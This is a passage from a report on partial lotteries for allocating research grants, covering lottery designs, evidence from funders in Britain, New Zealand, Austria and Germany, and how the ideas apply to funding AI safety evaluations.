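| C | 0.10, 0.35, 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.10–0.75 |
| D | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.05–0.40 |

An ordinary ranking would fund A and B.

In the simplest lottery, the funder sets a minimum score, rejects everything below it and gives the rest equal chances. With a minimum of 0.3, D drops out and A, B and C each have a two-thirds chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reports that most funders' lotteries work this way and points out a flaw. A's lowest review score is higher than C's highest, yet a third of the time the draw funds B and C instead of A.

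The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public research funder, confines the draw to proposals near the funding line. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out the procedure:

1. A statistical model estimates the quality *θ* of each proposal from its scores, correcting for reviewers who are generally harsh or generous.
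2. The funder calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the probabilities that each of the other proposals is at least as good: *ER*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 + Σ<sub>*k*≠*i*</sub> Pr(*θ*<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *θ*<sub>*k*</sub>).
3. It puts a 50% credible interval around each rank. According to the model, this range has an even chance of containing the true rank.
4. The expected rank of the last affordable proposal becomes the provisional funding line. The funder accepts proposals whose intervals lie entirely on the better side of the line, rejects those entirely on the worse side, and draws lots among the rest.

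The rule works the same way with scores and ranges in place of ranks and intervals. The line is then B's average, 0.7. A wins an award because its range starts above the line, and D gets none because its range ends below it. B and C both have ranges that include 0.7, so each has a 50% chance of the second award.

The Swiss rule tends to produce small lotteries. Heyard and colleagues applied it to fellowship proposals that five panels discussed in February 2020, with 11 to 18 proposals per panel. The medicine panel and the science and engineering panel would each have drawn two winners from four proposals, and the other three panels would have needed no draw. The lotteries are small partly because the foundation chose 50% intervals, which Heyard and colleagues call a political choice. Lotteries are controversial, and the foundation wanted to avoid the larger draws that wider intervals would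 have produced.

Goldberg and colleagues propose an alternative called MERIT, which ignores the averages and uses only the ranges. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be the better one. MERIT considers every ranking consistent with the ranges and chooses the chances that do best in the worst case. For *k* awards, it finds the chances *p* that solve

max<sub>*p*</sub> min<sub>*σ*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> · 1{*σ*(*i*) ≤ *k*},

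where the chances add up to *k*, *σ* is a possible true ranking, and 1{*σ*(*i*) ≤ *k*} is 1 if proposal *i* is in the top *k* of that ranking and 0 if it isn't. The sum is the number of truly top proposals that the funder can expect to pick.

In the example, A is better than C and D in every possible ranking, so A must be in the top two. Second place could belong to B, C, or even D, because D's best review is slightly above B's worst. MERIT therefore funds A and gives each of the others a one-third chance. In the worst case, it picks an average of 1⅓ of the true top two. An ordinary ranking or the Swiss rule would pick only one if D were really second.

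The fourth design, the Clipped Linear Lottery, comes from Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*. The chance of funding rises in a straight line with the average score:

chance = slope × score + constant.

Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. The funder picks the slope, then finds the constant that makes the chances add up to the number of awards. The paper's example has four candidates, two awards, a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6. With the scores above, B gets 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8 and C gets 0.2. A's result is 1.2, which counts as 1, and D's is −0.2, which counts as 0. The steeper the slope, the fewer proposals are in the draw and the closer the outcome is to an ordinary ranking.

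| Proposal | Ranking | Equal chances above 0.3 | Swiss rule | MERIT | Clipped Linear Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

MERIT gives B and D the same chance although B's average is half a point higher. Equal chances make sense for a funder that doesn't trust the numbers on the scale, but would be hard to explain to B's applicants. The designs often differ less in practice. On 353 real Swiss grant proposals, MERIT and the Swiss rule each put fewer than 4% of proposals in the draw.

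### How much one review can matter

If C's most generous reviewer had given 0.65 instead of 0.75, C's range would no longer reach the Swiss funding line. C's chance would fall from a half to zero, and B would be certain to win. Chances can jump similarly under MERIT. If D's best review fell from 0.40 to 0.30, D's range would no longer overlap with B's, and D's chance would drop from a third to zero. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, the same change to C's review would lower C's chance only from 0.20 to 0.17.

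Goldberg and colleagues (2026) searched real reviews for the largest effects of this kind, assuming that 10% of proposals win. At two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, changing one review by one point on a ten-point scale could change a paper's chance of winning by more than 0.3 under either MERIT or the Swiss rule. The largest shift was 0.92, for the Swiss rule applied to Swiss grant proposals scored on a six-point scale.

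These are worst cases, and most one-point changes would have much less effect. The team also built its ranges by leaving out one reviewer at a time, whereas the Swiss foundation uses its own statistical model, so the figures don't exactly describe the foundation's process. An ordinary ranking is even more sensitive, since one point can take a proposal from certain rejection to certain funding. Still, a funder that adopts a lottery to stop small score differences from deciding the outcome should know that most designs only move the problem to the edges of the draw.

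Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, changing one review by *δ* changes all the proposals' chances by at most 2*wδ*/*r* in total, where *w* is the slope and *r* is the number of reviews per proposal. The lottery also avoids an odd result that Goldberg and colleagues found in the Swiss data in 2025. Under the Swiss rule, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.52, because the new funding line brought more competitors into the draw.

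Gradual chances can conflict with the principle that a clearly better proposal should never lose to a clearly worse one. If every range were very narrow, that principle would require a strict ranking, and a tiny change in a score could again decide whether a proposal is funded. A funder most worried about one reviewer's influence has good reason to prefer the Clipped Linear Lottery, which is also simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. But it is largely untried. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, knew of no funder that had given proposals in the same draw different chances.

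### Why noise alone doesn't justify a lottery

Reviewers' scores contain a lot of error, but that alone does not justify drawing lots. In their 2025 paper, Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder can never gain expected value by randomising if it fully trusts a probability model of how scores relate to quality.

The proof is short. Once the funder has seen the scores *y*, the model gives each possible set of winners *S* an expected value. A lottery that picks each set with probability *q*<sub>*S*</sub> has an expected value equal to the weighted average of these, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it:

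Σ<sub>*S*</sub> *q*<sub>*S*</sub> E[*V*(*S*) | *y*] ≤ max<sub>*S*</sub> E[*V*(*S*) | *y*].

The funder can therefore do at least as well by choosing the best set. This holds for any measure of value, including one that accounts for gaps and overlaps between evaluations.

With three reviewers and a gap of a third of a point between two proposals, for example, a funder that picks the higher score will be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The scores are weak evidence, but ignoring them makes the choice worse. If the scores are exactly tied, tossing a coin doesn't make the choice any better or worse.

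The theorem leaves two ways to defend a lottery. The funder may not trust any probability model, which is the case MERIT was designed for. Or the lottery may change something the theorem treats as fixed, such as how much time people spend on proposals or what the funder learns afterwards.

The first defence is weaker if average scores predict results even among proposals below the line. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, asking which it should have accepted if it had more places. For any number of extra places, choosing by average score would have picked papers with more citations over a two-year follow-up than a lottery would. Wang also tested a "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal the others would reject. With 10% more places, ranking papers by how far one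 reviewer's score stood out from the rest did about as well as a lottery, and choosing by average score beat it by 7.75 percentile points.

This is evidence against drawing lots widely, but it is little help in judging a narrow draw. Wang's lottery covered all the rejected papers, including very weak ones, whereas funders normally screen out very weak proposals before drawing lots. The results also cover only the 69.8% of papers whose citations Wang could verify.

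### Honest ties and shorter meetings

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that review panels can't accurately identify the best proposals. They want reviewers to select a group of good proposals and winners to be drawn from that group at random. Part of the appeal is honesty, because an applicant who loses the draw knows the panel did not judge the project inferior.

But a panel can be unsure which of two proposals is better without the two being equally good, as the 62% example shows. A funder can be just as honest by funding the higher-scoring proposal and telling the other applicant that the decision was close. The case for a draw is stronger when the scores are level, since panels must then find some other reason to prefer one proposal and may fall back on the applicant's fame. Being open about a draw could also damage trust. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven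 research* warns that giving peer review less weight may reduce public trust in research funding, and an AI company that dislikes a test's results might try to discredit the test by saying it was funded through a draw.

A lottery can also save panels time because panellists can "agree to disagree" about similar proposals near the funding line, as the UK government's Metascience Unit says in a passage quoted by Goldberg and colleagues. Heyard and colleagues add that long discussions of such proposals increase the risk of biased decisions. These discussions may also do little to improve decisions. In a Finnish study that Heyard and colleagues cite, two panels that had discussed the same proposals agreed with each other no more closely than the external reviewers' average scores did.

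How much of reviewers' time a lottery saves depends on when the draw takes place. Under the Swiss rule, panel members still read and score every proposal that reaches them, so the lottery spares them only the final argument. A draw before peer review would save much more, and *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* describes a German scheme that works this way. For funders of AI evaluations, discussion may also do more than rank proposals. If two reviewers disagree about whether a simulated fraud is realistic, their argument could improve the test, and that benefit would be lost if a draw replaced the discussion.

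### Less effort wasted on applications

The best theoretical argument for lotteries concerns applicants. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) treat a funding round as a contest in which applicants compete by giving up research time to write proposals.

In their model, each applicant has a project of value *v* and decides how strong a proposal to write. A proposal of strength *x* costs *x*²/*v* in lost research, so strong proposals cost more, but less so for people with good ideas. Writing helps people think, so they recover a share *k* of the cost. A grant may also bring prestige or promotion, worth *v*₀ to the applicant but nothing to the funder. Each applicant chooses *x* to maximise

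(chance of funding) × (*v* + *v*₀) − (1 − *k*) × *x*²/*v*.

Suppose reviewers judge strength perfectly and the funder can pay for the best 15% of projects. The standard for winning rises until the applicant at the cutoff would gain nothing by entering. If the standard were lower, people with weaker projects would also find it worth competing. As awards become scarcer, the cutoff rises, and the effort needed to win approaches the value of the grant.

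The table shows how this affects the average funded project. It uses Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative assumptions, in which project values range from 0.25 to 1, good ideas are rare, and applicants recover a third of their costs. It also assumes perfect reviewers and no prestige.

| Share of applicants funded | Value per award | Effort wasted per award | Net gain per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
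| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

If the funder can still pay for only 15% of applicants but lets the best 45% into a lottery, each entrant has a one-in-three chance of winning. Entry is therefore worth a third of a grant, and people spend a third as much on getting in. Three applicants qualify for every award, so the waste per award is the same 0.38 as when the funder pays for 45%. The net gain is 0.28 instead of 0.18. In general, a lottery's efficiency depends on the share of applicants who qualify, not the share who win.

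The theorem on deterministic choice is consistent with this because it assumes the proposals are fixed, whereas in the contest model the lottery changes how people write them.

However, the lottery lowers the average value of a funded project from 0.81 to 0.66, so it is better than the contest only if the funder also counts applicants' time as a loss. Funders of AI safety evaluations probably should count it, since many of the people writing proposals could be building tests instead.

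The model's numbers deserve little weight because Gross and Bergstrom did not fit their assumptions to data. Noisy review also reduces the waste, since applicants have less reason to polish a proposal if reviewers can't see the difference. Prestige increases the waste, and in the model it can make a very selective programme do science more harm than good. A compromise is to sort proposals into several tiers with different chances of funding, which would give up some of the saving but fund better projects.

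Two anecdotes support the idea that the effort researchers put into applications depends more on competition than on paperwork. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form in 2014, but researchers spent more time on their proposals. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation switched to a two-stage process in 2012, partly to reduce applicants' workload, but the total workload hardly changed.

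It is unclear how much time a lottery would save applicants in AI safety. Coefficient Giving expected its application to take less than a day. But if the model is right, ambitious teams will spend far longer than the form requires, especially in rounds as selective as the UK AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants.

*Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?*, an opinion article, objects that applicants facing a lottery would develop their ideas less thoroughly. Gross and Bergstrom count this reduction in effort as a benefit. Whether it is one depends on *k*, the share of the application work that is useful even without funding. Time spent on a sales pitch is mostly wasted, but a team that builds five sample tasks and runs them on a current model has started the project. If a funder asks for sample tasks, a lottery would therefore remove less waste and could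 do more harm by making applicants careless.

### Protection from bias

Fang and Casadevall also expect lotteries to reduce bias and make grantees more diverse in seniority, race and gender. A fair draw can't favour any of the proposals in it, but reviewers still decide which ones enter. If they mark down unfamiliar ideas, as Boudreau and colleagues found, an unusual proposal may never reach the draw.

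Feliciani and colleagues used simulations to compare several kinds of lottery with ordinary peer review. Lotteries that only break ties hardly differed from peer review in fairness or in success at funding the proposals that reviewers thought best. When some highly rated proposals could win without entering the draw, the results varied a lot with the details of that bypass.

A wide draw protects against bias better than a narrow one, but it also discards more of the information in the scores. The right width depends on whether scores near the line contain more bias or more information, and a funder can't tell which from the scores alone. A funder that suspects a specific bias, such as reviewers marking down proposals on new threats, could correct for it directly by adding a point to those proposals or reviewing them separately. Neither a lottery nor a correction can help people who never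 apply. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues also raise this limit in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (2024).

### Learning from random assignment

Because the draw picks winners by chance, winners and losers should be similar on average, so any later difference between them shows what the money achieved. A funder could use this comparison to learn how often losing teams build their tests anyway, which would be useful when AI companies and governments are also paying for tests.

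A lottery can also help funders test reviewers' scores. Studies of these scores usually cover only the best-scoring projects. If a wide draw also funds some proposals with middling scores, the funder can check whether they turn out worse than those with high scores. The Clipped Linear Lottery suits this well because every proposal in the draw has a known chance of funding, which the funder can adjust for in the analysis.

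It is much harder to learn whether a lottery selects better projects than a panel does. Stafford and colleagues calculated that a randomised trial would need 264 funded studies, half chosen by each method, to detect a moderate difference (0.4 of a standard deviation) with 90% power. At a 20% success rate, that means 1,320 applications, and they estimate that a large health research funder would take about seven years just to make the awards.

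AI safety funders make far fewer grants, and would need more than 13 rounds the size of the UK institute's 20-project programme to reach 264. But they would see results much sooner than in the health example, where Stafford and colleagues expected final results no earlier than year 17. A single funder shouldn't adopt a lottery mainly to learn from it, but several funders with a common protocol might find the argument more persuasive.

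### A lottery reproduces the mix of proposals in its pool

For funders of AI evaluations, the biggest limit of lotteries is that they don't correct for crowding, where many proposals address the same threat. Suppose 50 proposals pass review, 30 of them on cyberattacks, and the funder draws ten winners with equal chances. On average, six awards (10 × 30/50) would go to cyberattack proposals, while a threat with only one proposal would have an 80% chance of getting no test.

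If *m* of the 50 proposals address a threat, the chance that none of them wins is C(50 − *m*, 10) / C(50, 10), where C(*n*, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten proposals from *n*.

| Eligible proposals on the threat | Expected awards | Chance of no award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 64% |
| 5 | 1 | 31% |
| 30 | 6 | Less than 0.01% |

If the other 20 proposals each address a different threat, the draw will on average fund four of them and leave 16 threats without a new test. About one draw in seven will give eight or more awards to proposals on cyberattacks. Repeating the round helps slowly, because if the same mix of proposals comes in each time, a threat with one proposal per round has a 51% chance of missing out three times in a row.

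A lottery spreads money across threats only in proportion to what people propose, because none of the four designs takes account of the threat a proposal addresses. A funder that adopts a lottery to spread its money more widely may not realise this. An ordinary ranking will on average fund the same mix if scores are unrelated to the threat, and fewer neglected threats if reviewers penalise unfamiliar subjects. A lottery might make crowding worse if a lower bar for entry attracts mostly quick proposals on threats that are already easy to test.

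In *Should we fund research randomly?*, Bedessem (2019) objects to lotteries because projects that look equally good in isolation may differ in value through their connections to other work. In 1941, for example, the geneticists Beadle and Tatum studied how genes relate to enzymes by growing mould without certain nutrients. They chose vitamins that food companies wanted to measure, so the same experiments served two fields. Bedessem is mainly criticising proposals to hand out most public money for basic science by lot, and the objection has less force against a draw between two proposals. But it still applies when one would be the seventh test of cyberattacks and the other would be the first test of whether agents mislead their supervisors, since their marginal values probably differ even if their scores are equal.

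Equal scores are therefore not enough to justify a draw. The funder should also value each proposal in the draw about equally as an addition to the evaluations it has already chosen. It could arrange this by running a separate lottery within each threat category.

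## What happened when funders drew lots

Research funders have used partial lotteries since at least 2013, and several have published results. Most of the programmes described here give small grants for academic research or teaching, where a bad choice does little harm, and none chooses AI safety evaluations. Their results are still the best available evidence on who applies to a lottery, how much work it saves and whether applicants accept it.

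### Small grants at the British Academy

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, gives grants of up to £10,000 for projects lasting up to two years. Since 2022, its Fellows have checked only whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from those that pass. Around 60% pass, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, the Academy received over 1,200 applications and made 244 grants. If 60% passed again, each application that passed had about a one-in-three chance of a grant.

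The pool of applicants has grown by about 70% since the change. This is a before-and-after comparison, so the lottery may not be the only cause. Resubmissions may account for some of the growth. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026* (2026) lets applicants resubmit a proposal once, unchanged, if it passed the threshold but lost the draw. In a round like the latest one, about 480 proposals would pass the threshold and lose the draw. If applicants resubmitted half of them, they would add about 240 applications to a later round with almost no effort.

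But resubmission can't explain much of the early growth. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that applications were already up 32% over the first two rounds. After the 2026 round, unsuccessful applicants will have to wait at least one full round before resubmitting. If applications then fall sharply, resubmissions were probably a large part of the increase.

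Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the change in applicant numbers for the Academy's small grants with the change at two of its fellowship schemes. They estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year. This comparison is stronger because it makes a general rise in demand for research money a less likely explanation. But fellowships serve a different purpose, so anything that raised demand only for small sums, such as cuts to universities' own research budgets, would still look like an effect of the lottery.

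### A randomised comparison in New Zealand

The Health Research Council of New Zealand awards its Explorer Grants by drawing lots among shortlisted applicants. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used the draw as a randomised trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years.

Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95% credible interval from 0.67 to 1.39. They earned citations at 1.06 times the losers' rate, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.43. The grants might therefore have cut publications by a third, raised them by 39% or made no difference. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, said in a summary by HERC, Oxford's health economics centre, that the results were inconclusive but an important proof of concept.

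Even a precise result couldn't have shown whether a lottery chooses better than a panel, because both groups had passed the same review and entered the same draw.

A funder of AI evaluations might need fewer teams if it compared how often winners and losers built their tests. If 80% of winners and 40% of losers did so, 23 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

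### Austria's 1000 Ideas

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) set up its 1000 Ideas programme to fund unconventional basic research with a high risk of failure. The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the programme for the fund in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026). In five calls between 2020 and 2025, the programme received 1,135 applications and made 107 grants, the largest just under €190,000.

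Applicants submit anonymous proposals. Two members of the fund's scientific board score each one, and an international jury focuses on the best. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and enters others it considers worthy of funding in a lottery. The board then draws a similar number of winners using sealed letters.

Presumably, then, the jury chooses about half the grants and the rest are drawn by lot, so the jury's choices can be tested against chance. With around 53 grants in each group, however, a study would have a good chance of detecting only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. Vingre and colleagues mainly compare 1000 Ideas with the fund's ordinary project grants, which are larger, run longer and don't have anonymous applications, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the lottery.

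### A draw before review in Germany

Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education held its draw before asking for full proposals. Its Freiraum programme pays up to €400,000 for new approaches to university teaching. In 2024, applicants first sent a statement of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation received 6,033 statements, removed the ineligible ones and drew 500 from the remaining 5,792. Those selected could write a full proposal, and 461 did. Reviewers assessed these in the usual way, and the foundation funded 152 projects.

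*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* compares the 2023 and 2024 rounds with 2022, when the foundation reviewed the first 600 proposals to arrive. Other things changed too. For example, each proposal had two expert reviewers instead of one, alongside a student reviewer.

### Who applied and who won

The winners became more diverse in both the British and the German schemes:

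| Scheme and group | Share of applicants, before → after | Share of winners, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| British Academy, Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| British Academy, Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| British Academy, all non-white researchers | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% |
| Freiraum, women (2022 → 2024) | 41% → 45% | 38% → 47% |

The first two rows come from the Academy's announcement. In both, the share of winners rose by exactly as much as the share of applicants, which suggests the lottery mostly changed who applied. In the third row, based on interim figures the Academy's chief executive gave Times Higher Education, the gap between applicants and winners almost closed. The two sets of figures cover different groups and leave it unclear how much the new procedure helped people once they had applied.

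The chief executive, Hetan Shah, said he had not anticipated the effect on who applies. He thinks that doing something radical sent a signal to people who had previously ruled themselves out. He may be right, but a funder might send a similar signal by advertising in new places or shortening its application form. The share of awards won by researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, including independent scholars, rose only slightly, from 85% before the change to 87% after it.

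The German result is weaker evidence for lotteries than it looks. A first-come, first-served round favours people who can set aside other commitments to write a proposal quickly, so ending that rule might have helped women even without a draw. The study also used one-tailed tests, which assume in advance that women's share would not fall. With two-tailed tests, the increases among winners would not be significant at the 5% level.

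### Cost and time

The German study, which has the most detailed cost figures, estimates that writing, reviewing and administering proposals cost €4.19 million in 2024, about 8% of the money awarded. It estimates that the cost would have been €13.13 million if applicants had gone straight to full proposals, which would make the lottery-first procedure 68% cheaper. The higher figure depends on a survey in which applicants guessed whether they would have written a full proposal, and only 15.6% of applicants started it.

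Most of the saving seems to come from the short first stage, not from the draw. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 11 hours on a short statement and 72 on a full proposal. That comes to roughly 100,000 hours for the whole round, including review. Having two people read each eligible statement for ten minutes would have added about 1,900 hours, or 2%. Coefficient Giving already asks for a short expression of interest first, so a draw at that stage would save it little.

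Someone at the British Academy still has to read every application. The number of applications has risen by 70%, so the work on each must fall by about 41% to keep the total workload the same. The head of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, has said the trial reduced the burden on reviewers, but the announcement gives no figures for reviewers' hours.

In a small trial at the University of Leeds, the effect of the lottery is also hard to separate from that of other changes. Davies and Ingram report in *Sceptics and champions* that the university needed 14 reviewers for an internal fund, down from 20 the year before, and that unfinished reviews fell from 15 to zero. But the university had also replaced ten scored criteria with six yes-or-no questions and cut the reviews per application from three to two, which any funder could do without a lottery.

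There is little sign that applicants put in less effort under a lottery, although Gross and Bergstrom's contest model predicts they would. In a survey of Explorer Grant applicants cited by Vingre and colleagues, 69% said the lottery had not changed their approach and 75% said it had not changed the time they spent. Most Austrian applicants gave similar answers, though only 60% of winners and 48% of unfunded applicants had known about the lottery when they applied. Austria's draw may also have been too narrow to reduce effort much, because applicants who must first impress a jury still have good reason to polish their proposals.

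### Quality of the funded work

No programme has yet shown whether a lottery funds better or worse projects than a panel would. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to see what two-year grants had produced.

In Austria, 1000 Ideas projects showed no clear difference from ordinary grants in average citations, but their citation scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.0 against 2.5 after statistical adjustment. A programme for risky research should produce this wider spread with or without a lottery.

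German reviewers rated the full proposals about as good as they had expected. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could not read the proposals to assess their quality. They argue that whether an early draw lowers quality is an open question, since peer reviewers make mistakes too.

A rough calculation suggests that the loss could be large. If scores have reliability *R* and the values of proposals follow a normal distribution, the funded projects will on average be better than the pool by

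*i*√*R* standard deviations,

where *i* depends on how selective the funder is. Take *R* = 0.43, the figure for three reviewers who each have a reliability of 0.2. Choosing the best-scoring 152 of 461 randomly drawn proposals gives projects 0.7 standard deviations above average. Reviewing all 5,792 equally well and choosing the top 152 would give 1.5, but would take over 17,000 reviews.

Quick screening would cost much less. If two short readings had a combined reliability of 0.2, the 500 applicants selected would be 0.8 standard deviations above average, whereas 500 chosen by lot would be about average. Screening could bring back the biases the foundation wanted to avoid, so the choice depends on how bad those biases are.

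### What applicants and reviewers think

Support for lotteries depends on who is asked and when in the process the draw happens. Among people who answered the Austrian survey, 81% of funded applicants and 57% of unfunded applicants considered a partial lottery acceptable for 1000 Ideas. About half of each group also thought it increased the risk of funding poor projects. In Germany, 49.6% of applicants preferred the early draw and 47.8% preferred ordinary review. Applicants liked the early draw's lighter workload, but most thought ordinary review was fairer and would fund better projects.

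The Leeds trial illustrates the objections. Of 26 new applications, 14 failed the quality threshold and six met all six criteria and won funding. The other six met five criteria and went into a draw, but there was only enough money for one. Three of the 12 applicants who gave their views said the element of chance had put them off. One was frustrated that a lower-scoring proposal could win when theirs did not.

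Some Leeds reviewers found the yes-or-no questions too blunt. One also noticed that every extra proposal passed into the draw would lower the others' chances. A reviewer with a favourite could therefore improve its odds by failing other proposals. It would be worth checking whether reviewers become stricter when a draw follows.

Funders and evaluators have several replies to these criticisms. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that many interviewees think competitive funding already contains hidden randomness, which a lottery makes explicit. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder that began drawing lots in 2017, says the draw supplements peer review rather than replacing it. Shah said early-career researchers who lost the British Academy's draw could tell their universities they had passed the quality test, which made the rejection easier to report.

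That benefit requires funders to be open about their lotteries, and not all have been. Research Professional News' *Alexander von Humboldt Foundation adopted randomised process for whittling down applications* describes how the German foundation chose 17 of 33 borderline applications at random without telling applicants it had done so. The FWF has promised to explain its procedure better, set the criteria for using a draw in advance and report afterwards on how it applied those criteria.

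### The range of topics funded

No published study appears to compare the topics a funder supported with and without a lottery. This is the most important gap for a funder that hopes a draw will spread money across neglected threats.

The Volkswagen Foundation found that niche subjects were underrepresented and sometimes had no strong advocate among reviewers, so it let a jury pick 15 to 20 proposals and then put all the eligible proposals into a lottery drum. In Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* (2020), grant recipients said the method gave niche subjects a better chance. They may be right, but this was their opinion, and nobody had counted the subjects. Shah also gave no figures when saying that the British Academy now funds more ideas that "go against the stream".

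Vingre and colleagues found that among applicants in the Austrian draw, those whose earlier papers combined fields more unusually were more likely to win, by about 10 percentage points per standard deviation. They conclude that the lottery favours novelty. But if the draw was fair, the pattern must come from luck in a small sample or from the analysis, for example from pooling years with different odds.

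The result for proposals outside the draw is more believable. The same kind of publication record lowered their chance of funding by about two points, and a lottery can remove a penalty like that. However, these figures describe what applicants had published before, not the topics they proposed.

Reviewers may also pick unusual projects if a funder asks for them. Among the Austrian applicants surveyed, 57% of those the jury chose outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those in the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Still, the jury was told to look for radical ideas and doesn't seem to have avoided them.

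Applications to 1000 Ideas became more concentrated over time despite the lottery. The ten most common disciplines accounted for 66% in 2020 and 78% in 2025. Biology featured in 36% of all applications and 42% of grants. Some small fields also did well, such as sociology, with 5% of applications and 9% of grants. The grant figures combine the jury's choices with the draw, so they don't show what the lottery contributed.

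The theoretical case for lotteries is also incomplete. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018) notes that in some models random allocation helps scientists discover more significant truths than peer review does, but describes the models as fairly abstract. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), guidance from an international coalition for reforming research assessment, warns that an unlucky draw could give all the money to one discipline.

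Researchers could start to fill the gap by classifying the topics of British Academy awards made before and after 2022, using the title and summary the Academy publishes for each project it funds. They would also need the topics of rejected applications, to separate the effect of the draw from changes in what people proposed. Future trials may not collect topic data by default. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, lists outcomes that every lottery trial might report, and the examples include innovation, quality and diversity but not the range of topics.

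### Why grants for evaluations are different

Luck matters more when a funder makes only a few large grants. Suppose 10% of the proposals in a large eligible pool address a particular threat. If the funder draws 244 winners, as the British Academy did, at least one will almost certainly address that threat. With 20 winners, the number in the UK AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants, there is a 12% chance that none will. With 11, the number of recipients the AI Safety Fund announced in 2025, the chance is 31%. Each mistake also costs more, since a single grant for an evaluation can be millions of dollars.

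Some evaluations are also urgent. A historian who loses the British Academy's draw can try again later with little harm, but a test that a company needs before releasing a model in three months can't wait for another round. Drawing lots doesn't shorten the review that comes before it. The Austrian programme takes about five months from deadline to decision, and Freiraum's 2024 round took nearly eight from start to finish. A funder that knows it needs a test by a certain date should keep that test out of the draw.

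A threshold that works for small academic grants may be too low for evaluations that are dangerous to build badly. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a team may have to collect hazardous information and write correct answers, which others could misuse if they leaked. At Leeds, an application could enter the draw even if it failed one of four optional criteria. For these evaluations, secure handling of this material would have to be compulsory, and specialists would have to check it before the draw.

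Failure has different consequences too. About a fifth of Austrian winners said their original approach had not worked, and the FWF accepts this because researchers often learn something useful. A failed evaluation can also be useful if everyone knows it failed. A faulty test that appears to work is more dangerous, because a company may rely on it to conclude that its model is safe.

The FWF itself says lotteries have limits in large, long-term programmes, and CoARA advises funders to start with small calls and small projects. Funders of AI evaluations could follow this advice by drawing lots for pilot grants that pay for a few sample tasks. Specialists could then inspect those tasks before anyone pays for a full test.

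## Choosing a set of evaluations instead of ranking them singly

A funder who uses a ranking or a lottery picks each project without regard to which threats the others address. The funder can correct this by choosing the projects as a set, which requires estimating how much each threat matters and how likely each project is to reveal it.

### Why the top three may not be the best three

Suppose a funder can afford three grants of equal size and has six proposals. The three with the best scores would all test AI systems' skill at cyberattacks. The other three, in order of score, would test for help with biological weapons, attempts to undermine human oversight, and harm from several agents acting together.

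The funder gives each threat a weight, which combines how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how much an early finding would help. The weights are 10 for cyberattacks, 10 for biological weapons, 8 for oversight and 4 for multi-agent harm. The funder also estimates the chance that each project would reveal the danger if the danger exists, allowing for the possibility that the team never finishes or the test measures the wrong thing.

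The coverage value of a set of projects *S* is

*F*(*S*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub> (1 − Π<sub>*i*∈*S*</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>)),

where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of threat *j* and *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the chance that project *i* would reveal it. The product is the chance that every project in the set misses the threat, so the outer bracket is the chance that at least one finds it.

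The three cyber projects have chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. All of them would miss the danger with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so together they are worth 10 × 0.9 = 9.0. The funder could instead choose one project at a time, always taking the one that adds most to those already chosen:

| Proposal, in score order | Chance | Adds if chosen first | Adds after the first cyber test | Adds after the biological test too |
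|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.6 | **6.0** | | |
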